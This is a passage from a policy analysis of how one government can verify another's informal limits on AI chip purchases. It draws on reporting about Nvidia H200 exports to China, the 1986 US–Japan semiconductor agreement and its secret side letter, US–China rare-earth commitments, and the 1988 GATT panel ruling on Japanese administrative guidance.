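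These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a Chinese university's procurement result from October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. Dealers' margins and scarcity inflate that price, but they can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

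Earlier sales probably don't explain the gap, since Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stockpile as sales, or may have recorded them under intermediaries elsewhere. Alternatively, the stockpile may be much smaller than the two sources believed. Anyone verifying a chip cap would need to know which explanation is right, because the difference could be hundreds of thousands of chips.

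### A gap in the American rules

Outsiders could also misread American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally withdraw the text for another 18 months. In the meantime it was unclear whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

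On 31 May 2026, the department issued guidance to close the gap. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company because a letter already bound it. While the gap was open, a foreign government could have misjudged Nvidia's obligations if it inferred them from the sales of a competitor that had no letter.

In November 2026 BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and restricted the renting of chips abroad. This time the limit is public. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H200s. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS itself.

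However, the rule leaves the earlier period in dispute. Its statements about the legal status of existing data centres that served Chinese companies remotely are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What each kind of source can get wrong

Outsiders know about the Chinese instructions almost entirely from anonymous sources, whereas the American letters came to light through the company that received them.

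| Instruction | Reported channel | How outsiders learned of it | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against the H20, 2024 | Window guidance | Anonymous sources | None reported |
| US licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Nvidia's securities filing | Yes, from a Commerce Department spokesperson |
| Questions about H20 purchases, August 2025 | Notices to firms | Anonymous sources | None reported |
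| Halt to RTX Pro 6000D tests and orders, September 2025 | Instruction to firms | Anonymous sources | None reported |
| Domestic chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | Guidance from an unnamed regulator | Anonymous sources | None reported |
| Pause on H200 orders, then purchases only if "necessary", January 2026 | Meetings with firms and notice to customs agents | Anonymous sources | None reported |
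| H200 allowances and storage outside the mainland, summer 2026 | Officials speaking to firms | Anonymous sources | None reported |
| US letter that bound Nvidia before the May 2026 guidance | Letter to Nvidia | Nvidia's own statement | None reported |

In this case, only anonymous sources can describe what officials said in a meeting, but they may have heard it second-hand or want to influence the policy they describe. A report can also look better supported than it is once other outlets repeat it. Many articles gave the figure of 10,000 chips per company, but it goes back to two people who spoke to the Financial Times in August about ByteDance and Tencent, and one who spoke to Reuters in November about "several" companies. The Reuters source may have been one of those two.

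Some details can be checked against records released later. The August report put the American allowance at up to 100,000 H200s per company. Licence data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The committee counted AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so its figure for Tencent may be consistent with the August report. No comparable Chinese record is public.

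Company filings are more reliable on the facts they cover, because a company that misleads its investors can face penalties and lawsuits. But companies disclose what matters financially. Nvidia had to explain a possible $5.5 billion charge, while a small supplier, or a large one with little stock at risk, might have received a similar letter and told nobody. A filing also summarises the letter in the company's own words. Forecasts in filings can also be wrong, as Nvidia's was when the H20 charge came to $4.5 billion. When Kress cited both geopolitics and competition as reasons for orders that never came, investors could not tell how much each had contributed.

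Government licence records are easy to misread. The committee's data covered December 2025 to May 2026 and showed approvals for 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. Chris McGuire, a former US official, responded that over 30 per cent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Four such companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or about 31 per cent, but the records list the entries as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Officials did not necessarily refuse the other 2.5 million, since applications can also be pending or withdrawn.

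Unlike licence records, customs statistics count goods that have crossed a border. However, they group AI chips with other computer parts and miss smuggled goods. Hong Kong is also a separate customs territory, so a chip from Taiwan or the United States can appear in another country's figures as an export to Hong Kong and never reach the mainland.

Supplier orders often change before customs data does, because a chip designer has to book components months before delivery. When Nvidia told suppliers to stop making the H20, outsiders got an early sign that it expected few sales. But a company may halt production after a rumour or because it has too much stock, so the order shows at best what Nvidia thought Chinese officials would do.

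The procurement result for the university's two H200 cards gives a date and a price, but it doesn't show whether Beijing permitted the purchase. The purchase fits the report that Beijing would allow chips for university research, but the cards could equally have come through an intermediary who never asked for permission.

### How imports can fall without a refusal

The H200 case also shows why a search for rejected applications could find nothing. In January, officials told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. A company that wanted it for an ordinary cloud service had to guess whether that use counted as necessary. If it guessed that the use did not count, it placed no order and filed no application, so there was no shipment for customs to stop.

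The arrangement reported in July could hide even more, because it produces approvals. Suppose that ten companies each want 100,000 chips, and an official tells them that requests for more than 10,000 are unlikely to succeed. Each asks for 10,000, and the ministry approves them all. A foreign government that had negotiated access to every licensing file would see ten applications and ten approvals, although the companies had wanted 900,000 more chips in total.

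The stockpile in Hong Kong is visible only because someone moved the chips before Beijing had approved their import. Even there, the reports describe officials withholding approval, not rejecting applications.

Records filed with another government, such as sellers' applications for American licences, can help to estimate what companies would have bought. The applications covered more than 3.4 million chips, whereas tens of thousands reportedly entered the mainland with Beijing's permission. The first figure overstates demand, since a seller may apply for more than its customers will order, and several sellers may apply to supply the same customer. The leaders of the relevant congressional committees can demand such records under a 2018 law, according to a statement from the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, but a foreign government has no such right.

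Prices and orders also support the reports that something other than weak demand was holding down H200 imports. By late October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, as AsiaOne reported. The price would not have tripled without demand for the H200, and the orders show that these companies were still interested in Nvidia's products. This evidence does not show which official was responsible for holding down imports or what the limit was.

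Nvidia's sales in China will be harder to interpret as evidence of Beijing's informal limit in 2027. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of next year's Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, and four people familiar with the plans linked the change to the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent may move up to half of its budget. Nvidia's sales could therefore look much the same whether Beijing keeps, drops or tightens its limit.

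## Promising a result and promising a rule: the US–Japan chip agreement of 1986

A government that can't read another state's informal instructions can try to bargain over their effects. The United States did this with Japan in the 1980s, when American chip makers complained that Japanese companies would not buy from them, but they could not point to any current law as the cause. The agreement the two governments signed in September 1986 is the closest precedent for a compute commitment carried out through administrative guidance, because it covered chips and MITI had to implement much of it by asking companies to cooperate.

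### Results, conduct and best efforts

A commitment of result is a promise that some outcome will hold. Northland made one when it promised that its firms would together own no more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. To check it, Southland needs a reliable count and a shared definition of which chips to include. If the count comes to 110,000, Northland has broken its promise, even if its officials tried hard to keep it.

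A commitment of conduct is a promise to act in a certain way, whatever the outcome. For example, Northland might promise to decide every application to import chips within 30 days. To check this, Southland would need the dates of applications and decisions, and it would learn almost nothing from the number of chips in the country. A promise not to discourage firms from buying foreign chips is also a commitment of conduct.

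Under a best-efforts commitment, a state promises to try to bring about an outcome without guaranteeing it. Suppose Northland promised its best efforts to keep its firms below 100,000 chips, and they now hold 110,000. To judge whether Northland kept its promise, Southland has to find out what Northland's officials asked of the firms and whether those officials had stronger powers that they chose not to use. A ministry with few legal powers may have tried and failed, but one that never contacted the firms could claim the same.

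Negotiators who disagree about which kind of commitment they want can choose words that leave the question open, as they did in 1986.

### The complaint against Japan

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represented American chip makers, asked the US government to act against what it considered unfair trade practices in Japan. American producers had 55 per cent of chip sales in Europe in 1984 but only 11 per cent in Japan (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). Japan had formally opened its market in 1975, so the association had to use the low share itself as evidence that hidden barriers remained.

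Irwin, an economist who worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, calls this evidence circumstantial in a longer account, *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Chip makers might simply have done best in their home markets. American companies had more than 83 per cent of sales in the United States.

American companies also accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling exports below their home price or below the cost of production. The investigations that followed gave Washington leverage, because Japanese exporters faced heavy duties if the two sides did not settle. The negotiators agreed shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, a day before the deadline.

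### What the main text required

The United States sent the main text to the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and GATT's *Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986) reproduces it. The most detailed provisions concern exports to the United States. Japanese exporters were to give MITI their costs and prices for each product, in a format the two governments had yet to agree on. The US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each company every quarter. If the US government believed that a company was selling for less, it could ask for consultations. Japan promised to take "appropriate actions available under laws and regulations in Japan" to prevent such sales.

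The provisions on other countries were much weaker. The SIA wanted dumping to end everywhere, because if chips were expensive only in the United States, American computer makers would be at a disadvantage and American chip makers would lose sales abroad. But Japan agreed only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices" for chips sold in other countries, and the text did not provide for action against a company that charged too little. The United States understood Japan to have promised to stop the dumping, a promise MITI later denied making. As Irwin notes, the stated purpose of the monitoring was to prevent dumping, so Japan had accepted at least some responsibility.

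On market access, Japan would "impress upon" its chip makers and users the need to take advantage of foreign supply. It would also set up an organisation to help foreign companies sell their chips and to assess the chips' quality on request. Both governments agreed that the improvement in access should be "gradual and steady" over five years. The text contains no figure for how much foreign companies should sell.

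The two governments had to consult at least three times a year at first, but they appointed no inspectors and no neutral referee. Exporters' data went to MITI, which could classify it as confidential. Under separate agreements, the companies gave the Commerce Department figures on their sales in the United States directly, but the department had to find its own evidence of sales in the rest of the world.

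### The secret letter

The 20 percent figure was in a side letter that both governments kept secret. In paragraph 2 of *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that within five years foreign-owned companies would make "at least slightly above 20 percent" of all chip sales in Japan. Japan added that it "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization".

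Taken literally, this is a forecast. Japan did not promise to achieve the share, which the paragraph makes partly dependent on competition and on the foreign companies' own sales efforts. Japan's only commitments concern its conduct. In paragraph 3, it agrees to encourage users to buy more foreign chips and to support foreign companies' sales.

The history of the talks supports the American reading better than the letter's wording does. Early in 1986 MITI reportedly offered a guarantee that Japan's five largest chip users would buy 20 per cent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990. The SIA turned it down because it would have raised the American share of the whole market to only about 13 per cent. In May the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, asked the head of MITI for 20 per cent. After that, Japanese officials must have known that the Americans would treat the figure as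 a target. But the earlier offer also shows that MITI knew how to give a guarantee, and the letter doesn't contain one. Most plausibly, Japan promised to try, and the number gave the Americans a way to judge its efforts.

Secrecy made the ambiguity worse. It let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but Irwin points out that it also left the United States holding Japan to a commitment whose text it could not show publicly. The trade representative's office withheld the letter even from other American agencies, although the Financial Times had printed part of it before the negotiations ended.

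| Subject | Japan's undertaking | Kind of commitment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to the United States | Act to prevent sales below a company's minimum price | Conduct, tied to a measurable price | Companies' costs and prices, and MITI's response to low ones |
| Exports to other countries | Monitor costs and prices "as appropriate" | Conduct | Whether MITI collected the data |
| Market access, main text | Urge Japanese companies to use foreign chips | Conduct | What MITI told buyers |
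| Market access, side letter | Encourage purchases, and welcome a share above 20 per cent | Disputed, probably best efforts | Market share, and what MITI did to raise it |

### How MITI carried it out

MITI had no legal power to make companies cut output or buy foreign chips. It tried to raise export prices by reducing how much companies sold. It issued forecasts of supply and demand that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it recommended that companies cut output by 10 per cent. Exporters also needed licences, and a company that ignored the guidance could face unexpected delays in getting them.

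At first companies evaded the guidelines easily. Chips leaked into other Asian markets, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip made one trip worth about $50,000. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American chip maker that stood to gain from higher prices, was reportedly among the least cooperative companies.

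On market access, MITI wrote to the largest chip buyers, met them, and surveyed their purchasing plans. Having to report these plans to the ministry gave companies a reason to include some foreign chips, much as the Chinese notices about Nvidia's H20 in 2025 gave firms a reason to avoid them.

### What Washington could see

American officials could see that the agreement was going badly without knowing what MITI had told anyone. They judged sales to third countries by price. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chip maker, into selling memory chips in Hong Kong for less than the minimum price. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators, whose government denied that such dumping was taking place. The invoices were good evidence about Oki, but they did not show whether MITI had tolerated the sale or Oki had ignored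 its guidance.

To measure market access, the SIA tracked the foreign share of the Japanese market each quarter. It was 8.5 per cent just before the agreement and 8.6 per cent in the second half of 1986. A steady rise to 20 per cent over five years would have brought it to about 9.7 per cent by the end of 1986. But nobody had agreed to a steady pace, and Irwin doubts that MITI could have made companies switch suppliers within a few months. The share rose to 9.0 per cent in the first quarter of 1987, but that figure came out only after Washington had begun to prepare sanctions.

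### The tariffs of 1987

On 17 April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share.

Neither failure was a clear breach of the main text. Japan had agreed to monitor prices in third countries without expressly agreeing to control them, and less than a year into a five-year agreement it was too early to conclude that the foreign share would miss 20 per cent. The strongest American argument was that a rise of a tenth of a point was hardly "gradual and steady". Even so, the United States was punishing Japan for missing results when Japan had mostly promised conduct. American officials acted hastily because they feared a backlash in Congress against another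 failed agreement with Japan. In March the Senate had voted 93 to 0 for a resolution calling on them to enforce this one.

The tariffs led Japanese companies to follow MITI's directives more closely, and within the agreement's first year dumping in third countries had largely stopped. Washington lifted $51 million of the dumping tariffs in June and the other $84 million in November, but kept the $165 million imposed over market share until 1991. Japan gave up monitoring third-country sales after a GATT panel ruled against the practice in 1988.

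### Counting to 20 per cent

In the first quarter of 1991, a few months before the agreement expired, the foreign share was 13.4 per cent by the figures that Irwin uses. During the dispute, rival methods of calculation gave 13.1 and 17.9 per cent, so foreign companies were either about seven points short of 20 per cent or only about two, depending on the method.

One difficulty was deciding what counted as the market. Large Japanese electronics companies made many chips for their own products, and this captive production came to about a quarter of the chips used in Japan. Suppose that companies in Japan use chips worth $100 million, of which they make $25 million for themselves and buy $12 million from foreign suppliers. The foreign share is 12 per cent of all the chips used but 16 per cent of the chips bought from other companies. According to Irwin, American figures left out captive production,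 and on that definition the SIA's own numbers put the foreign share of the Japanese market at nearly 20 per cent, close to the target, before the agreement was signed.

The definition of a foreign chip mattered too. The side letter refers to sales by foreign-owned companies, which would include chips that Texas Instruments made in Japan. In the main text, Japan offers support for sales of "foreign-produced" chips, which would apparently exclude those Texas Instruments chips.

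The two governments renewed the agreement in June 1991. They moved the number from the secret letter into the main text, gave foreign companies until the end of 1992 to reach it, and added that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Washington lifted the remaining tariffs in return. Bartl (1992) reported in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that some observers doubted the new agreement would work without enforcement measures. He thought that new sanctions could hurt the American electronics industry as much as Japan's, and that success would depend largely on whether American companies could prove themselves reliable suppliers.

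To almost everyone's surprise, the foreign share of Japan's chip market reached 20.2 per cent in the fourth quarter of 1992. By mid-1993 it had slipped to nearly 18 per cent, and Mickey Kantor, the US trade representative, asked for "emergency" consultations. He was treating 20 per cent as a minimum, although the two governments had agreed that it was not one.

### Was the number worth having?

Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official during the dispute, thought American negotiators handicapped themselves by refusing to ask for an explicit market share. In remarks that Irwin quotes, he said the Americans would ask for market access, and the Japanese would reply that the Americans already had it. The Americans would complain that they never sold anything, but when the Japanese asked how much they wanted to sell, the Americans had no answer.

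The foreign share more than doubled in the six years after the agreement. The best evidence that the agreement contributed comes from Irwin, who opposed import targets but credits the gradual increase mainly to MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American presence in Japan. He found little support for the theory that Japanese demand had shifted towards the kinds of chips that Americans made best. He attributes the wider recovery of the American chip industry to its move from memory chips into more specialised products, not to the agreement.

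Irwin also says that a weak Japanese economy helped the foreign share reach the target in 1992. Any market-share target has this problem, because the share depends on the size of the market as well as on foreign sales. If foreign companies sell $15 million of chips in a market of $100 million, they have 15 per cent. If the market then shrinks to $75 million while their sales stay the same, they have 20 per cent. In a boom, a ministry could press buyers hard and still miss the target because the whole market is growing.

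The SIA argued in 1990 that the target would be temporary, because market forces could take over once foreign companies reached 20 per cent. When they reached it, the association declined to give up the target, and some in the industry suggested raising it.

The dumping provisions had worse side effects. To raise prices, MITI had to get competing companies to limit output together. Prestowitz himself called it "the supreme irony" that American free-traders were asking Japan to cartelise its industry. According to market analysts, Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on a single type of memory chip in 1988. These profits came partly from a surge in demand and partly from the production cuts, and American computer makers bore much of the cost.

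The tariffs also strengthened MITI, because companies saw what could happen if they ignored it, and some officials there were reportedly pleased. The agreement increased the hidden official influence over the Japanese chip market that the Americans had complained about.

A cap on AI chips would avoid some of these problems. A ministry can more easily stop firms from buying chips than make them buy, so it is fairer to hold Northland to a maximum number of chips than it was to hold Japan to a minimum share. But the two states would still have to agree in advance whether to count chips that firms make for their own use or rent abroad. The cap would also give Northland's officials another reason to call firms with unpublished guidance. If Southland also wanted those firms to choose their suppliers freely, one promise might undermine the other.

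### "Appropriate levels" of rare earths

The United States is now trying to hold China to a result even less definite than the one in the side letter. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, aircraft and electronics. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. Shipments stopped while exporters applied to the commerce ministry, through a process that Reuters' *China's rare earth exports grind to a halt* (2025) described as relatively opaque.

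American descriptions of China's promises have since become weaker. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the fact sheet's terms, China would issue general licences for the benefit of American users. This was mainly a commitment about conduct, and an outsider could have checked much of it by seeing whether the controls were still in force. But China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) pointed out that Beijing had not explicitly confirmed some of the actions the White House attributed to it.

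By May 2026 the White House was saying only that China "will address US concerns" about shortages of yttrium and other minerals. According to S&P Global (2026), Beijing's later statements did not mention the subject. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* described the new wording as tacit acceptance that the controls would stay. Industry experts quoted in S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) saw the wording as political positioning rather than a concrete commitment.

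After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said the two sides were still working on American concerns "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels". The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which quotes this wording, found the Chinese statement light on details. The goal is a result, since it concerns shipments and not licences. But the two governments were describing work in progress, and it is doubtful that China promised anything. The sentence also has no number, deadline or list of materials. "Return" implies an earlier level, presumably from before April 2025, but gives no year. Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the leaders had made no headway on the restrictions themselves.

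Without an agreed measure, outsiders track shipments through Chinese customs data and what companies tell them about licences. Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026) reported before the summit that yttrium exports to the United States had risen that year but were still about half their 2024 level. China had sent none for two months and then 27 tons in July, the second-highest monthly total since January 2025. Officials could cite July as evidence of compliance or the previous two months as evidence of a breach. Some American companies had waited more than six months for licences, while others had recently received several at once.

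The choice of product also matters. Bloomberg Government's *US Rare Earth Firms Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (December 2025) cites market participants who said China had increased deliveries of finished magnets but was still restricting the materials American companies needed to make their own. Total shipments could therefore recover while an American magnet factory stood idle for lack of materials.

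Beijing's responsibility for the missing shipments is also unclear. Three sources told Reuters that some Chinese suppliers had declined to ship to the United States because they feared repercussions from Beijing. One source said that in four cases suppliers worried that the buyer might resell the material to banned users. Officials may never have refused these suppliers a licence or told them not to sell. China would still have to answer for the shortfall under a commitment of result, but it could claim to have complied if it had promised only to process applications promptly.

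Chinese officials have publicly framed their offers in terms of conduct. In October 2026 a commerce ministry spokesman offered to "continue facilitating the review and approval" of licences for Europe, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). European companies in China had asked for something similar but more exact, a commitment to a transparent and predictable application process. If such a process included published deadlines, applicants could at least check their waiting times against them.

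In November China extended its pause on a separate, wider set of rare-earth restrictions by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). That promise is easier to check, because the restrictions were announced publicly and either take effect or do not. It leaves the April 2025 licensing system in place, so the wait for yttrium continues.

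## When a non-binding request counts as an act of the state

The Chinese suppliers who stopped shipping yttrium did so because they feared Beijing, but as far as anyone can show, the decision was their own. To blame China for breaking a promise about its own conduct, another government would have to establish attribution, meaning that the conduct of these private firms legally counts as the conduct of the state. China could reply that cautious companies had made a commercial choice. Japan gave much the same reply in 1987, when the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, challenged under GATT Japan's requests to its chip makers. Japan lost, and the ruling is the leading precedent on administrative guidance in trade law.

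### The call and the purchase

When the Northland official telephones a data-centre operator with a request, the operator decides how many chips to buy. The request is an act of Northland because the official works for its government. The operator's decision is a private act unless a legal rule attributes it to the state.

Southland does not need that connection to check a cap on chips. Nor does it need it to check a promise that officials will not discourage purchases, because the call itself would break that promise. Attribution matters most when a state has promised not to restrict trade and trade falls after a request. Japan was in that position because GATT Article XI:1 forbids members to restrict exports.

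### Japan's defence

The EEC objected to how Japan was carrying out its 1986 chip agreement with the United States. MITI was asking Japanese companies not to sell chips below cost in other countries, which raised prices for European buyers. The EEC also said that some Japanese manufacturers had told it MITI was pressing them to export less.

In GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors* (1988), Japan answered that its monitoring was "mere watching". It said that MITI told companies when their prices were "extremely below cost", but set no minimum price, did not penalise companies that ignored its requests, and had never refused an export licence because of a price. Japan argued that companies avoided dumping in their own interest, because they had learned from disputes with the United States that it led to trouble. In Japan's view, Article XI:1 did not apply to those private decisions because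 it covered governments.

Japan added that its society was "not so feudalistic" that companies readily accepted non-binding requests. It also suggested that some manufacturers had cut deliveries for commercial reasons and found it convenient to blame MITI when foreign customers complained. That possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on firms' accounts of official pressure.

The EEC asked how mere watching could prevent dumping, and why two governments would need a formal agreement about it.

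### The panel's argument

The panel of three ruled against Japan in March 1988. Its argument on the requests has six steps:

1. Article XI:1 forbids members to restrict exports through quotas, export licences "or other measures". It exempts only duties, taxes and other charges.
2. A rule against exporting below a certain price is a restriction. GATT's members had already accepted this principle for imports, and the panel applied it to exports.
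3. Article XI:1 refers to "measures", whereas some other GATT provisions refer to laws or regulations. A measure can therefore breach it whatever the measure's legal status.
4. A non-binding request is equivalent to a mandatory rule if firms have enough reason to follow it and the restriction depends essentially on the government.
5. Japan's requests, together with the system around them, met both criteria.
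6. Japan had therefore restricted exports in breach of Article XI:1.

The third step defeats Japan's main defence, and the panel supported it with an argument Japan itself had made. In an earlier case about farm products, Japan could justify limits on imports only if it showed that it was restricting its own farmers' output, and it relied heavily on guidance to show this. When the other side objected that the guidance was a mere appeal to private parties, Japan replied that it made no difference whether effective measures were "mandatory and statutory".

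Without the fourth step, almost any remark by an official could count as a measure. The panel recognised that "not all non-mandatory requests" would qualify. It described a range of government involvement, from direct orders to occasional consultations with advisory committees, and noted that relations between government and industry vary by country and by case. The panel intended its two criteria to place Japan's system within that range.

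### Did firms have enough reason to comply?

Under the first criterion, the panel needed reasonable grounds to believe that firms had "sufficient incentives or disincentives" to follow a non-binding request. It did not require proof that MITI had threatened or punished anyone.

The panel relied on what the companies must have known. Japan had signed an agreement to monitor prices to prevent dumping, and in April 1987 it assured Washington that it had taken "appropriate action" to stop exports from being sold below cost. The panel reasoned that by then every relevant producer and exporter knew that selling below cost could put Japan in breach of a commitment and harm the country, and that MITI had the information to identify the seller.

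This part of the ruling is rather weak. A company that sold cheaply would keep the profit, while the harm would fall on Japan as a whole. Being identified would deter the company only if it expected MITI to act, and the panel named no consequence for an individual seller. The law provided for up to six months in prison or a fine of ¥200,000, but only for exporters that failed to report their prices or reported them falsely. An exporter could truthfully report a price below cost without committing that offence.

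The panel accepted that these incentives had not been enough by themselves, because some companies had kept producing and selling as before. It concluded that the government had needed to do more, which led to the second criterion.

### Did the restriction depend on the government?

The second criterion was that the restriction must be "essentially dependent on Government action or intervention". Much of the best evidence came from a position paper that Japan had given the United States in April 1987, shortly before the American tariffs took effect. Japan said in Geneva that its monitoring was only watching, but in the paper it said it had "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs" and tightened its export licensing. It also described cutbacks as "recently-ordered".

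According to the passages of the paper that the EEC quoted, MITI had guided companies in February to produce 23 per cent less in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986. In March it asked for a further reduction, to 32 per cent below the same level. The first figure is more than twice the 10 per cent cut that Irwin gives for February, perhaps because the two use different baselines.

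Japan had reason to exaggerate its role when speaking to Washington, to show that it was keeping its promise, and to play it down in Geneva. The panel took what Japan had told Washington largely at face value, but it also examined how the system worked. Producers regularly reported their costs, and exporters had to report their prices. MITI repeated its requests when companies did not comply. Every quarter it issued a forecast of supply and demand, drawn up with a committee that included producers, and it expected companies to adjust their output to roughly match the forecast.

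The panel also compared companies' behaviour over time. Between September 1986 and January 1987, when MITI applied less pressure, companies produced and sold quantities that included what MITI later called "false demand". The panel took this as a sign of what they would do if left alone. MITI then revised its forecast and tightened its monitoring.

The United States was threatening tariffs in the same months, so some companies may have changed their behavior because they feared tariffs rather than MITI. Japan's claim about self-interest was therefore partly plausible. But Japan had weakened it by telling the panel that if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI's concern, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse". Japan added that manufacturers understood their long-term interests, but the panel read the admission about collapse as confirmation that the mechanism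 needed MITI.

Japan also said that monitoring helped "stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". A company might well prefer high prices and still undercut its rivals if it expected them to do the same. If MITI's monitoring removed that fear, the outcome required both the companies' self-interest and the government's involvement, and evidence that companies wanted it would not show that they could have reached it alone.

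The panel concluded that Japan had put "maximum possible pressure" on companies and that its system differed from formal export controls only in form. The panel did not need to show how far prices had risen to reach this conclusion. Singapore said the price of a memory chip had risen from $1.80 to $2.70, but demand, exchange rates and product cycles also affected prices. The panel found only "some evidence" of an increase after the measures.

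### Slow licences and requests to buy

The panel ruled separately on delays in export licensing. In January 1987 MITI had lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, because some exporters were splitting contracts to avoid the requirement. Applications almost doubled. Until November 1987, MITI also checked costs and prices before issuing each licence, and some applicants waited up to three months.

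Japan said the delays were purely administrative and pointed out again that it had refused nobody because of price, but the panel still found a breach. In an earlier case, GATT's members had accepted that an import licence issued on the fifth working day was automatic and therefore not a restriction. The panel applied the same standard to exports and found that licences taking up to three months were not automatic.

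This finding did not depend on the two criteria, because issuing licences is the government's own job and the panel did not have to attribute a company's choice to Japan. A licensing delay is also easier to verify. An applicant can prove a three-month wait with the dated application and reply, or with the application alone if no reply ever comes. In a modern complaint about AI chips, though, the United States or China would probably invoke GATT's national security exception, which played no part in the panel's findings.

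The EEC also argued, without success, that MITI's requests to buy foreign chips favoured American companies, and that Japanese buyers might think they were expected to prefer American products whatever the requests said. The panel called this "conjecture". It found no preference in MITI's guidance, and sales in Japan from other foreign sources had grown faster than American sales. The United States told the panel that there was no secret understanding on preferential access. There was a secret letter, but its 20 per cent figure covered foreign-owned companies in general.

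### How Japan changed its monitoring

Before GATT's governing council adopted the panel's report in May 1988, Japan put its own interpretation on the record. According to the GATT minutes, Japan maintained that asking companies not to export below cost was not in itself a breach, because the panel had condemned only the system as a whole. The United States agreed that the panel had found no individual measure unlawful. The EEC refused to accept that a government could interpret a ruling in its own way, and Hong Kong insisted that interpretation was up to the council.

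Japan still had to satisfy the EEC without breaking its agreement with Washington. An unnamed MITI official told reporters that it was "almost impossible" to find a solution between the two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. The GATT council discussed the matter again at four meetings between December 1988 and June 1989, according to GATT's *Report on Work since the Forty-Fourth Session* (1989).

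Japan announced its solution in March 1989. It would collect price data only after chips had been exported and would abolish the forecast committee (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). It would still ask companies not to sell below cost, but only "in general terms" and separately from export controls. In June the EEC stated what it understood Japan to have promised, including that MITI would not act on particular export prices or interfere with production levels. Japan confirmed this and said the changes had applied since 1 June, according to the GATT minutes.

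Japan therefore kept the requests but removed much of what had made them effective. An exporter could check some of the changes itself, such as whether MITI still asked for prices before shipment. A foreign government had more difficulty knowing whether an official on the telephone was still speaking in general terms. Other GATT members said they would judge Japan by its practice.

### The film case

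The United States tested how far the 1988 ruling extended in a dispute over the Japanese market for photographic film, where the American company Kodak competed with Fuji. It complained that Japan had used guidance, plans and policy statements since the 1960s to shape film distribution in ways that kept imports out. It relied mainly on a GATT provision that allows a complaint even when a measure breaks no rule, if the measure takes away market access that the complaining country had expected from a tariff cut.

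According to the WTO account, Japan argued that a measure had to provide a benefit or impose a legally binding obligation "or the substantive equivalent". It accepted that some "regulatory" guidance in effect replaced formal government action, but argued that "promotional" guidance, which urges companies to do what is in their interest anyway, should not count as a measure.

The WTO panel declined to sort guidance into these two categories and held that the 1988 criteria were not the only possible test. It said that where government and business cooperate closely, even "non-binding, hortatory wording" in a policy statement could affect companies much as a binding measure would. It also warned that not everything an official says is a measure, and that whether a private act can be attributed to a government has to be decided case by case.

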